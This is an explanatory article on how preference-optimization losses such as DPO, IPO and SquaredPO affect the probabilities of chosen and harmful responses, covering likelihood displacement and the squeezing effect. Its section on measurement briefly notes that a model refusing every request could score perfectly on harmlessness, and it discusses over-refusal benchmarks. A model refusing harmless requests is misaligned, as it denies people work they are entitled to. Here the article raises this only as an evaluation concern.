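# Training objectives that lower the probability of harmful responses in preference optimization

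## What does it mean to lower the probability of a harmful response?

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt: a chosen response, which annotators preferred, and a rejected response, which they did not. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers use it to make models more helpful and safer. In safety training, the rejected response may be working instructions for fraud. Several newer training objectives push harder to lower the probability of responses labeled "unsafe". "Less probable" can mean less probable than the chosen response or less probable than before training, and DPO ensures only the first.

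### The log-probability of a response

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the text before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Because these products are tiny, researchers use their natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If a model gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, the response has a log-probability of −69.3, or a probability of about 8 in 10³¹. Almost any specific long response is this improbable, so it is more useful to measure how much training changes the probability.

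Before preference training, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and make those answers more likely by minimising their negative log-probability. They then freeze a copy of the model, called the reference model, to measure later changes against. Preference training starts from the same weights. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. A log-ratio of +5 means the response has become about 148 times as likely as it was at the start of preference training, and −5 means it has become about 1/148 as likely.

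### How DPO turns pairs into a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a more direct alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older procedure, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses the way annotators would. They then train the language model to earn a high score, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's.

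The shortcut rests on a piece of algebra. The penalised problem has a known best solution: the probability of each response is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of the response, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, puts the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another at σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels, and the reward model drops out of the calculation. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

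$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_w - \rho_l]\big), \qquad \rho_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)
$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected response, with log-ratios ρ_w and ρ_l. The model in training is π_θ, and the reference model is π_ref. Training averages this loss over all pairs. The expression in square brackets is the pairwise margin, which is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. At the first step the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

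In the original problem, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the loss, it sets how large the margin must grow before the pressure to widen it eases. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a margin of 10 brings the sigmoid to 0.73; with β = 0.5, which they used for summarising forum posts, a margin of 2 is enough. A small β therefore tends to let the model move further from the reference. But Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), who propose a rival loss in *Suan*, varied β while training a Llama-3.1 model and found that it did not predictably limit this drift under DPO, and that the quality of the model's answers collapsed at β = 0.01.

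### Equal margins, different outcomes

The DPO loss depends on the two log-ratios only through their difference. Suppose the rejected response is the harmful one and β is 0.1. Three quite different training results then have the same loss.

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Pairwise margin | Loss | Harmful response compared with before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.313 | about 148 times less likely |
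| −20 | −30 | 10 | 0.313 | about 10¹³ times less likely |
| +20 | +10 | 10 | 0.313 | about 22,000 times more likely |

With (+5, −5), the safe response becomes more likely and the harmful one less likely, which is what most people imagine when they hear that a model has learned to prefer the safe answer. With (−20, −30), the harmful response becomes far less likely, but the safe one also becomes about half a billion times less likely. With (+20, +10), the model becomes more likely to produce the exact harmful text that the annotators rejected, yet the loss still falls from 0.693 to 0.313. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these outcomes as separate pathways by which a margin can grow. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a rejected probability close to zero gives the lowest loss whatever the chosen response's probability is,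 so a low loss does not guarantee that the chosen response stays likely.

The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model's parameters, has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues write the update for any loss on a pair as

$$
d_w \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - d_l \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)
$$

where d_w is the push-up weight on the chosen response and d_l the push-down weight on the rejected one. For DPO both weights equal β·σ(−β × margin). In all three rows of the table that comes to 0.027, so the next step presses on the harmful response exactly as hard when it has become 22,000 times more likely as when it has almost disappeared. DPO is not peculiar in this. Cherednichenko and Klypa note that most losses of its type depend on the model only through the difference between the two log-probabilities.

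### Safety labels and the harmful response

So far we have treated the harmful response as the rejected one, but real data do not guarantee that. These objectives are most often tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). Llama-family models answered prompts across 19 categories of harm, from insults to human trafficking. More than 28 annotators, working with AI assistance, then judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Many experiments use a smaller version, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry contains a prompt and two responses, labels each response safe or unsafe, and marks which response is more helpful and which is safer.

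Judgements of helpfulness and safety can conflict. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), who introduce a variant of DPO with a safety margin in *SafeDPO*, give the example of a user who asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. One answer supplies tactics and an alibi, and the other suggests breathing exercises and talking to a friend. Kim and colleagues told their human raters to mark the first answer as helpful but harmful. They observe that the original annotators often labelled answers like the second as both safe and helpful. The annotators' instructions therefore partly determine how often the two judgements conflict.

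When Kim and colleagues ran ordinary DPO with the more helpful answer as the chosen response, the share of safe answers fell from 45.5% in the reference model to 37.6%. DPO had worked as designed, but the chosen response was harmful in enough pairs to make the model less safe.

Choosing the safer answer in each pair does not fully solve the problem, because the safer of two harmful answers is still harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini rated 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe in a check of 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Only 6,962 pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. These figures come from a single automatic judge, and a more lenient one would find more such pairs, but the share of unsafe chosen responses is too high to attribute to the judge alone. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025),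 by contrast, every training pair consists of a safe response and a harmful one.

### How researchers measure the result

Most safety experiments measure what a model writes after training, usually by its harmless ratio, the share of its answers that a judge rates as safe. Kim and colleagues generate one answer to each test prompt and count it as safe if a cost model, a network trained to score harm, gives it a cost of zero or less. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on the same data, uses the same rule. Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a second judge, asking it for a score from 0 to 10. The reference model's harmless ratio was 45.5% according to the cost model and 53.0% according to GPT-4. That difference is about as large as the drop caused by training on helpfulness, so comparisons across judges are not very informative.

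The harmless ratio also differs from the probability of the harmful response in a training pair. That response is one string of text, and a model can give the same dangerous advice in many other ways. Training can make the recorded string much less likely while a paraphrase remains likely, and a model can become safer overall even if some recorded strings become more likely. Falling log-ratios are therefore only indirect evidence about safety, and a high harmless ratio doesn't directly show what happened to the log-ratios.

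A model could reach a perfect harmless ratio by refusing every request, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses fully or in part. Kim and colleagues use XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts, some of which only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, so researchers can check both whether a model refuses harmless requests and whether it answers unsafe ones.

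Degeneration is the loss of fluent or useful text. Rafailov and colleagues saw an extreme case when they tried a cruder loss function, which raised the log-probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one without DPO's weight that shrinks as the margin grows. Asked to summarise a forum post, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. A judge that checks only for harm may well pass such output, since it contains no dangerous advice. Cherednichenko and Klypa had this problem with their collapsed DPO model, whose rate of unsafe answers to malicious prompts no longer measured safety.

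### Three meanings of an asymmetric penalty

Researchers have changed different parts of the loss to penalize harmful responses more strongly, and "asymmetric penalty" can refer to any of these changes. The three rows of the table above help distinguish them.

One change is to require a larger margin between the chosen and rejected responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) subtract an offset inside the sigmoid, so the loss stays high until the chosen response leads by more. They use a larger offset for stronger preferences, citing harmful or toxic content as a case where annotators have a strong preference. SafeDPO's safety margin, Δ, is a constant offset for pairs of one safe and one harmful response. With an offset of 2, the loss rises from 0.313 to 1.313 and both weights rise from 0.027 to 0.073 in every row of the table, including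 the row where the harmful response has become more likely. The offset makes the training step larger but does not change its direction.

The simplest way to put more weight on pushing down the rejected response is to give each log-ratio its own coefficient in place of the shared β. *AdaDPO* (2026) has a loss of this form, although its purpose is to even out the two gradients. If the chosen response keeps the coefficient 0.1 and the rejected response gets 0.2, the rows no longer have equal losses. The loss is 0.20 for (+5, −5), 0.02 for (−20, −30) and 0.69 for (+20, +10). The extra weight therefore gives the highest loss to the case in which the harmful response gained probability, but it gives the lowest loss to the case in which the safe response also became much less likely.

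The remaining option is a separate loss term on the harmful response that depends on that response's own log-ratio, not on the margin. DIL-BCE, one of the losses that Chen and colleagues compare, has the push-down weight σ(rejected log-ratio). This weight is almost 1 at a log-ratio of +10, 0.007 at −5, and practically zero at −30. It is therefore large while the harmful response is more likely than it was at the start and fades once the response is much less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) works similarly and needs no chosen response.

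This arithmetic assumes that training can set the two log-ratios independently. In a real model, the same parameters produce both responses, so a step that lowers the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other. Why do chosen and rejected responses so often become less likely together, and which responses gain the probability they lose? Can a safety margin or a separate loss on the harmful response keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, or is something else needed? It also matters how strongly training can penalize harmful responses before the model produces degenerate text or refuses harmless requests, and whether harmful responses absent from the training data become less likely too.

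## Why do the chosen and rejected responses often become less likely together?

DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, and the pairwise margin grows only because the rejected response loses more. Researchers call the drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement", a term used by Razin and colleagues (2025).

Reports that chosen and rejected responses both lose probability go back to 2024. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), Pal and colleagues saw chosen responses become less likely during DPO on datasets where the two responses in a pair differed by only a few words. Rafailov and three co-authors described the joint fall the same year in a follow-up to the original DPO paper. It is hard to say who saw it first, since *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with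 Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) cites six papers from 2024 alone.

The fall can be large. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on 100 preference pairs. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61, from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell by 178, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the margin between them grew by 117. Training does not normally run for a thousand passes, so the size of this fall is not typical.

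Pipano and colleagues used a more ordinary setup, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes on about 92,900 pairs of forum-post summaries. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in every later pass. When they trained the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on a different dataset, the figure was 35.57%, so whether the fall continues depends a good deal on the model and the data.

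### The two rate equations

Chen and colleagues abbreviate the update for a loss on a pair of responses as d_w·s_w − d_l·s_l, where s_w and s_l are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. Each gradient has one number per parameter and gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that response's log-probability fastest. The loss determines only the push-up weight d_w and the push-down weight d_l, because the gradients depend only on the model and the two texts.

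For a small step, the change in a response's log-probability is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the step. (To get a dot product, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) Taking the dot product of each gradient with the update gives the rates at which the two log-probabilities change:

$$
\text{chosen} = d_w \lVert s_w \rVert^2 - d_l\,(s_w \cdot s_l)
$$

$$
\text{rejected} = d_w\,(s_w \cdot s_l) - d_l \lVert s_l \rVert^2
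$$

The double bars denote a gradient's norm, or its length as a vector. The learning rate multiplies both lines and does not change their signs.

In the chosen response's equation, the first term is the effect of its own gradient, which always raises its probability. The second term is a side effect of pushing the rejected response down. If the dot product s_w · s_l is zero, there is no side effect and the two responses move independently. If it is negative, pushing the rejected response down raises the chosen response's probability further. If it is positive, the side effect lowers the chosen response's probability, and the net change is a decrease when the second term is larger than the first. Chen and colleagues find that the dot product is typically positive in fine-tuning.

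Yuan and colleagues derived the same equations in 2024 for losses that depend on a margin, and called the coupling "gradient entanglement". Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to losses that treat the chosen and rejected responses in separate terms.

The margin's growth rate is the chosen rate minus the rejected rate. When both weights equal some positive number d, as in DPO, this difference is d‖s_w − s_l‖², which is never negative. A small enough DPO step on a pair therefore never shrinks that pair's margin, whichever way the two responses move. A developer who watches only the loss or the margin will see steady progress even while both responses become less likely.

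### When the chosen response holds and the rejected one falls

The cosine of the angle between the two gradients, written ρ without a subscript, measures how much they overlap (ρ_w and ρ_l are still the log-ratios). Then s_w · s_l = ρ‖s_w‖‖s_l‖, and ρ ranges from −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions to 1 when they point in the same direction.

Suppose that ρ and both weights are positive. The chosen response holds its probability or gains if d_w‖s_w‖² is at least d_l·ρ‖s_w‖‖s_l‖. Dividing both sides by d_l‖s_w‖² gives a lower limit on the ratio d_w/d_l. The same steps on the rejected response's equation give an upper limit, and together they read

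$$
\rho\,\frac{\lVert s_l \rVert}{\lVert s_w \rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert s_l \rVert}{\lVert s_w \rVert}
$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. They write the same condition in logarithms, as an interval centred on log(‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖) that extends by |log ρ| on each side. Both responses become less likely if the ratio is below the band, and more likely if it is above. When ρ is zero or negative, there is no conflict, and any positive weights work.

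The table works through some cases with ρ = 0.8 and a chosen gradient of norm 1.

| Norm of rejected gradient | d_w | d_l | Band for d_w/d_l | Chosen rate | Rejected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 to 1.25 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 to 1.25 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 to 2.5 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 to 2.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 to 2.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |

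With equal norms and equal weights, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. Doubling the push-down weight makes the rejected response fall six times as fast, but the chosen response now falls too, even though the margin grows faster, by 0.6 instead of 0.4. This is awkward for safety training because increasing the push-down weight on a harmful response can make both responses less likely in a pair where only the harmful one was falling.

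Even without extra pressure, plain DPO can make both responses less likely, as happens with equal weights and a rejected gradient of norm 2. In this example, the push-up weight must be at least 1.6 times the push-down weight to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely. At three times, the rejected response also becomes more likely. In safety training that would be the worse failure, because the rejected response is the harmful one.

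The band narrows as the gradients overlap more, because its upper limit is 1/ρ² times its lower limit. This ratio is 4 when ρ is 0.5, about 1.6 when ρ is 0.8, and about 1.1 when ρ is 0.95.

### The weights in DPO and IPO

DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2024, cannot adjust the ratio because each method's two weights are always equal. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared distance between the pairwise margin and a target λ. In the numerical columns below, β is 0.1 and λ is 1/(2β) = 5.

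| Loss | Push-up weight d_w | Push-down weight d_l | Both weights at margin 0 | At margin 5 | At margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β·σ(−β × margin) | β·σ(−β × margin) | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| IPO | 2(λ − margin) | 2(λ − margin) | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The absolute sizes of the two losses' weights are not comparable, since developers choose the learning rate separately, but the ratio d_w/d_l is. For DPO, this ratio is 1 at every margin and for every β, so the chosen response loses probability along with the rejected one whenever ρ‖s_l‖ is larger than ‖s_w‖. Changing β or the margin changes the size of the step but not this condition.

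IPO differs once the margin passes its target, λ. Both weights then turn negative and the whole update reverses, so a chosen response that was losing probability starts to regain it. This limits how far training on one pair can lower the probability of both its responses, but it doesn't prevent the fall while the margin is below λ.

SimPO is a variant that divides each response's log-probability by its length, so its ratio is the rejected response's length divided by the chosen one's. If the rejected response is twice as long, the ratio is 2. This helps when the rejected gradient is large only because the response is long. Yuan and colleagues still saw the average log-probability per token fall for both responses under SimPO.

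### Why the gradients overlap

Yuan and colleagues trace the overlap between the two responses' gradients to tokens that the responses share. They first consider a case in which each response is a single token, the two tokens differ, and training changes only the model's last layer. If the model initially gives M possible tokens equal probability, the dot product of the two gradients is −‖h‖²/M, where h is the internal vector from which the last layer computes the probabilities. The dot product is negative because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the others'. In this case, DPO makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as its users expect.

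The chosen and rejected responses can become less likely together when they continue with the same words after the point where they differ. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". Training pushes the probability of the shared words up after "Positive" and down after "Negative", although the two contexts are nearly identical. The gradient for a token is larger when the model gives that token a lower probability. Yuan and colleagues, following Pal and colleagues, assume that the shared words are less likely after the rejected word than after the chosen one. Under this assumption, the downward push on the shared words is stronger than the upward push.

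Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the next shared token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.5 after the rejected word. Suppose also that the model was evenly split between the chosen and rejected words, and that one training step is scaled to raise the chosen word's log-probability by 1. By their formula, the same step changes the shared token's log-probability in the chosen response by −0.08. Thirteen such tokens outweigh the gain, so the chosen response as a whole becomes less likely even though the word that makes it right becomes more likely.

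To test this, they trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short posts and varied only the wording of the responses. The chosen response gained probability when each response was one token long. It lost probability when both responses shared an ending, and lost more when the ending was longer. The cosine between the two responses' gradients stayed negative for one-token responses and rose with the length of the ending. Within a pair, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in different directions, while those for some of the shared words had a cosine close to 1.

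Sasaki and Sato provide indirect evidence from larger models. For five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, they computed the difference between the chosen and rejected gradients and multiplied it by β. More than 90% of the resulting entries were near zero in every model, compared with 4% to 20% for the chosen gradient alone. They attribute this to tokens that appear in both responses, whose contributions cancel in the subtraction. Multiplying by β also shrinks every entry, so cancellation may not explain the whole gap.

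Shared wording is a less convincing explanation for safety data, where a refusal and instructions for fraud may have few words in common. For such pairs, other researchers look at how similarly the model represents the two responses internally.

The condition depends on the gradients' norms as well as their overlap. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient often has the larger norm, which is why their DPO runs ended with both responses less likely more often than with both more likely. Longer responses have more tokens to contribute to the gradient, and unlikely tokens contribute more than likely ones. This suggests that the fall could reinforce itself, since a rejected response that loses probability may acquire a larger gradient and lower the chosen response's probability further. The steady decline that Pipano and colleagues measured in Llama-3 would fit this account, but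 they did not track gradient norms.

*Rethinking DPO* makes a related argument about imbalance, based on the fact that the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4, the loss is four times as sensitive to a change in the rejected probability as to the same change in the chosen one when the rejected probability is 0.1, and forty times as sensitive when it is 0.01. The paper concludes that updates become unbounded as the rejected probability approaches zero, but this does not follow for updates to the model's parameters. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the large factor cancels, and the weight on lowering the rejected response's log-probability stays at or below β. The argument does explain why the loss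 is lowest where the rejected response is almost impossible.

### How well the condition matches real training

The band follows algebraically from the rate equations, so comparing it with training runs mostly tests whether a calculation for one pair and one small step holds in practice. Chen and colleagues trained on batches of 32 pairs, where each pair changes parameters that all the others share. They also used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the actual update does not exactly follow the two gradients.

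The match is still good. In their runs with Pythia-410M, a small open model, the ratio for DPO and IPO repeatedly dropped below the band, and both responses became less likely. CPO, which adds a constant to the push-up weight, often came close to the upper limit or exceeded it, and both responses became more likely. With Pythia-2.8B, the ratio left the band in the same ways, but the probabilities changed more. The effect was milder with Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratio under DPO fluctuated around the band and the chosen response slowly became less likely.

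There were exceptions, such as a Mistral-7B run in which Chen and colleagues applied reward calibration, their method for steering the ratio toward the middle of the band. The probabilities of both responses still fell together for short stretches, although the ratio was largely inside the band. Chen and colleagues also show their results only in plots and don't count how often the band gave the right direction, so their evidence supports using the condition to diagnose these changes more than to predict them precisely.

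*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds evidence by deliberately changing one of the weights. It multiplies the rejected response's gradient by a factor that can become small, which effectively reduces d_l. According to the rate equations, this should weaken the downward push on the chosen response and, if the reduction is large enough, let the rejected response rise. As predicted, the chosen responses recovered probability, and in some LLaMA-7B runs the rejected responses gained it, with changes of +0.08 and +2.17 in two configurations. The paper attributes those gains to the upward push on the chosen response carrying over to the rejected one.

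### What the loss allows at its optimum

The rate equations describe single training steps, while Pipano and colleagues examine where training could end up by asking which problem the DPO loss actually solves.

In the original problem behind DPO, the KL penalty covers every possible response. Pipano and colleagues define a second problem in which the penalty covers only the responses that the dataset contains for each prompt, usually two, so the model can move probability to any other text without penalty. They prove that this second problem leads to exactly the same loss, because DPO's derivation compares only the chosen and rejected responses. At an optimum, shifting a little probability from one to the other must not improve the objective, and that condition is the same in both problems.

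Training can reach a very different solution when the penalty is summed over only the chosen and rejected responses instead of all possible responses. Let t be a response's new probability divided by its reference probability. Each response adds its reference probability times f(t) to the penalty, where f(t) = t log t for the KL divergence. This function is zero at t = 1 and negative between 0 and 1, with its lowest point at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The sum over all possible responses is never negative, but the sum over only two can be, so training reduces the penalty by making both of them less likely.

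Their main result on likelihood displacement assumes that, for each prompt, some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response inside it. Every optimal solution of the second problem then gives each response in the data, chosen or rejected, at most 1/e of its reference probability, so both log-ratios are −1 or lower. The proof is by contradiction. If a response in the data kept more than this, moving the excess probability to the best response outside the data would shrink the penalty without lowering the reward, so the solution would not be optimal.

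A small example shows that the loss can be the same whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and the rewards are 1.0 for the best response outside the data, 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one. The formula that Pipano and colleagues derive for the optimum gives log-ratios of −3 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one, so both become less likely. The margin of 3 times β is 0.3, the difference between the chosen and rejected rewards. Log-ratios of +1 and −2 would make the chosen response more likely, but they have the same margin and so the same loss.

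The assumption is mild, because two responses are a tiny sample of everything a model could write. By the same formula, even a chosen response that is better than any alternative gains probability only if its reward exceeds that of the best outside response by more than β.

The theorem shows that the loss does not rule out a fall in both probabilities, but it does not establish that training reaches such a solution. The same loss also solves the original problem, in which a good chosen response can become more likely. As Pipano and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem concerns optimal solutions and leaves out the starting point, the optimizer and the number of steps. Whether a given step moves toward a joint fall depends on the gradients. Asadi and colleagues proved the result for DPO in 2025, and Pipano and colleagues extended it to other penalties.

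### SquaredPO

The extension suggests a remedy. If the low point of f at 0.37 permits the fall, a function whose low point is at 1 or above should remove that incentive. Pipano and colleagues choose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at exactly 1, and call the resulting loss SquaredPO:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_w e^{-\rho_w} - \rho_l e^{-\rho_l}]\big)
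$$

This is DPO with a separate, changing β for each response. If the chosen response has a log-ratio of −2, its β is about 7.4 times the original value. Pipano and colleagues interpret the larger β as stronger regularization that pulls the response back toward its reference probability.

The formula also suggests that SquaredPO stops pushing the rejected response down much earlier in its fall than DPO does, so the chosen response has less time to fall with it. With β = 0.01, the value used in training, the SquaredPO loss is already down to 0.0006 if the chosen response stays where it was and the rejected one reaches a log-ratio of −5. DPO with the same β needs a margin of about 742 to reach that loss.

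In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme losses disappeared. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, only 4.21% kept losing it in every later pass under SquaredPO, compared with 99.63% under DPO. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the shares were 1.64% under SquaredPO and 35.57% under DPO.

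GPT-4 also compared each trained model's summaries with those the model wrote before training. The table includes Huang and colleagues' earlier loss, χPO, whose f has its minimum at 0.57.

| Loss | Minimum of f | Win rate after 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

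After four passes, the losses rank as the theory suggests. SquaredPO avoided the damage that DPO did with longer training, but its win rate of 51% means it barely improved on the starting model at summarization. After one pass, SquaredPO and DPO scored nearly the same on two general benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

Pipano and colleagues used the same β for all three losses, a standard choice for DPO that they did not tune for SquaredPO. Since SquaredPO relaxes much sooner at that value, the comparison cannot separate the benefit of moving the minimum of f from that of gentler training overall. DPO runs with a larger β, or stopped at the same rejected log-ratio, would help to distinguish them. The researchers prove that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent the fall in their setting, but not that it is sufficient. Some chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO,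 which suggests that it is not.

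## Where does the lost probability go?

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. The model stays as safe as before if probability moves from one wording of a refusal to another, but becomes less safe if it moves from refusals to harmful instructions. The loss can be the same in both cases.

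### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that lowering the probability of an unlikely token mainly raises the probability of the token that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw score for each token (its logit) into a probability. The softmax takes the exponential of every logit and divides each result by the sum of them all.

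A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability changes every logit. With a step size of 1 on the logits, it adds each token's current probability to that token's logit, then subtracts 1 from the target's logit. Suppose the next token has four options, A to D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the step pushes down D. The logits of A, B and C rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09, while D's falls by 0.99. The sum of the exponentiated logits grows by a factor of 1.756, so only A gains probability, because only its logit rises by more than log 1.756, or 0.563.

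| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Push down D | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Push down A | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Push down D and push up B | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.003 |

When the step pushes down D, D loses 0.008 but A gains 0.103, about 13 times as much. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. Pushing down A has a gentler effect because all three other options gain.

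Ren and Sutherland prove that the target always loses probability and that the most likely of the other options always gains. The remaining options tend to lose more when the distribution is more peaked and the target less likely. Both conditions are common in DPO because language models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens, and rejected responses often come from people or other models, so the model in training may assign them low probability from the start.

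Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real training by running DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text all lost probability during training. They also added up the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the chosen responses, and this sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Because the most likely token can change during training, the sum measures how peaked the model's predictions are, not the probability of any particular response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

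Their remedy is to run supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. After four passes of DPO on Qwen1.5-1.8B, GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the standard pipeline in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 Haiku did in 60%. In safety training, however, this remedy would mean first teaching the model to write the harmful responses.

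Squeezing can sometimes help safety. If the model already refuses a request, its most likely next token probably begins a refusal, and lowering the probability of an unlikely harmful response should make that refusal even more likely. The danger is greater when the most likely token begins a different harmful answer.

### Why squeezing is not the whole explanation

DPO also pushes the chosen response up, as in the last row of the table. If B is the chosen token and D the rejected one, B's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the effects on A and C cancel. B's probability then doubles, and the favourite becomes less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that the chosen token cannot become less likely when each response is one token and training changes only the last layer. They conclude that squeezing does not fully explain likelihood displacement.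 Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the chosen and rejected tokens follow dissimilar contexts, as they often do once two longer responses have diverged.

Later work does not always distinguish the two ideas. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats them as the same phenomenon and attributes it to updates that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but the paper argues that the reduction is often too small.

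### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement needs long responses or many examples. Their prompts asked a model whether it would say a certain statement, and the model replied with a single token. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of words and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

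| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Similar words that gained | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | yes | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | no | yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | yes | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no | yes, yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes | none notable |
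| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure | maybe, no, never |

The table groups tokens that differ only in capital letters or a leading space, but the model treats these as separate tokens. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 without any change in meaning because the probability went to other forms of "yes". Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign because the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. They call it catastrophic when much worse responses gain probability. In these experiments, displacement was catastrophic for the pairs of similar words; for example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" more likely.

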